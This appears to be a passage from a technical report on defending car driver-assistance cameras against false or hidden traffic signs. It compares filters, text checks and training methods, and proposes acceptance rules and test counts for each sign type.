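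An additional sensor helps only if the software uses its readings. *Phantom of the ADAS* suggests that the Tesla it tested may have followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, reacting to what its camera detected even when radar and ultrasound detected nothing. This policy makes sense for a pedestrian but less so for a STOP sign on a motorway, where stopping for a false sign may be more dangerous than missing a real one.

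A filter on the camera can remove an attack before the software processes the image. Kühr and colleagues found that an infrared filter reduced the success of their infrared display from 100% to zero, though such a filter may make the camera worse in low light. They also wrote software to detect the display by its unusual colours. It raised two false alarms in about 27,000 ordinary images but missed up to 45% of the smaller displays. Both defences affect temporary and permanent signs in the same way.

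### Filters that search for adversarial patterns

Ma and colleagues tested three defences that look for suspicious regions in the image against their DiffSign attack.

| Defence | Method | False sign still succeeded | Genuine signs still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | A second detector looks for adversarial patches | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | Marks suspicious regions and covers them | 58% | Not reported |
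| NutNet | Looks for regions unlike ordinary images | 44% | 4% |

NutNet reduced the attack most, but a car using it would detect a DiffSign poster 11 times as often as a genuine sign, so a detection would be evidence for a poster over a genuine sign. If frames were independent, a tracker that needs four detections in a row would accept the poster after 46 frames on average and a genuine sign after about 400,000. NAPGuard has almost no effect on the detection of genuine signs, but it does little to stop the attack.

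Simpler filters, such as blurring the image or adding noise, stopped some attacks at high strength but made ordinary detection worse. Ma and colleagues concluded that these filters were impractical.

Checking the sign's text is a more promising approach. When the description used to generate a false STOP sign left out the text, only 19% of people still recognised the result as a STOP sign, but the detector did so in 82% of cases. If the car accepted only signs with readable letters, an attacker would have to include them, and people would notice the false sign more easily. One existing defence, ContraNet, compares the detector's result with the meaning of the image. It caught false signs without text but missed those with text-like shapes that people may not be able to read. A text check should suit temporary signs too, since they also carry readable words and numbers.

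Better training can also help the network that reads a sign. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) introduces a training method called LAMDA and compares it with nine other defences on two sets of sign images. LAMDA was the only one that consistently improved resistance to shadows, natural light effects and RP2 stickers. It adds no computing in the car. But it cannot recover a sign the detector missed, and the tests did not cover posters that imitate signs.

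### Why false signs are harder to stop

Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hiding attacks has to work at only one of the car's chances to store the sign, while a defence against appearing attacks has to work at all of them. They left testing this to future work, but their system-level formulas show how large the difference is.

Suppose a car has five independent chances to store a sign, and the designer wants attacks to succeed in no more than 5% of approaches. A hiding attack has to succeed at all five chances, so the designer can tolerate a success rate of up to 55% at each one. An appearing attack has to succeed only once, so its success rate at each chance must be no more than 1%. NutNet cut the success rate of an appearing attack to 44% per frame. If a defence achieved the same rate at each chance, the car would still store the false sign in 94% of approaches.

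If the filter's results are correlated, the attack's overall success rate could be closer to 44% than to 94%. This is better for the defender on average, but it also means some posters would work nearly every time, and adding another filter of the same kind would not help much against them.

The imbalance is smaller if the car keeps checking signs after storing them, because it can then delete a false sign before braking. If it checks a sign only when storing it, a false sign has five chances to be stored and none to be deleted. However, repeated checks also give the car more chances to delete a real sign by mistake. With five independent checks and a 1% error rate for each, the car would lose 4.9% of real signs if one failed check were enough for deletion. It should therefore delete a STOP sign in town only if two different checks fail.

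### Rules and tests by sign type

Euro NCAP's road test covers at least 2,000 km in three to five countries. Every change in the displayed limit counts as an event, so even a brief false limit lowers the score. Because the test takes place in ordinary traffic, designers need separate tests for attacks and blocked views.

The number of test runs should depend on how serious a failure would be. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes for a false STOP sign less than 1% of the time, testers need 299 runs without a failure. That many runs is practical only with recorded video or a simulator, supported by fewer runs on a track.

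| Sign | Accept | Keep | Replace | Delete early | Tests to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP, town street | At even odds or better, in time for comfortable braking | Until most of the car has passed it | Only if another class leads clearly | If the car turns off, or two different checks find no sign | Stops after a lorry hides the sign for a minute; stops when a pattern hides the sign only within 12 m |
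| STOP, fast road | At odds of 99 to 1, with support from an independent check | Until most of the car has passed it | If close readings show another class | After a short run of clear misses, or one failed check | Does not brake hard for a half-second billboard sign or a full-size poster |
| Lower speed limit | If it is a legal value at a fixed position; slow down gently | Until the next sign or a turn; add a question mark after a long gap | With the next limit the car passes | If the sign moves along the road with a vehicle | Ignores a sticker on a lorry; slows by no more than 3 m/s² for a false limit |
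| Higher speed limit | If distant and close readings agree; ask the driver before speeding up | As for a lower limit | With the next limit the car passes | If a later check fails | Does not speed up when a 35 sign reads as 85 for only part of the approach |
| Temporary limit | As for other limits, with no penalty for a missing map entry | Until an end sign, a new limit or a turn | With the next limit the car passes | If live data shows that the roadworks have ended | Shows an unmapped limit within 2.0 seconds of passing it; shows nothing on a later drive after the crew removes the sign |
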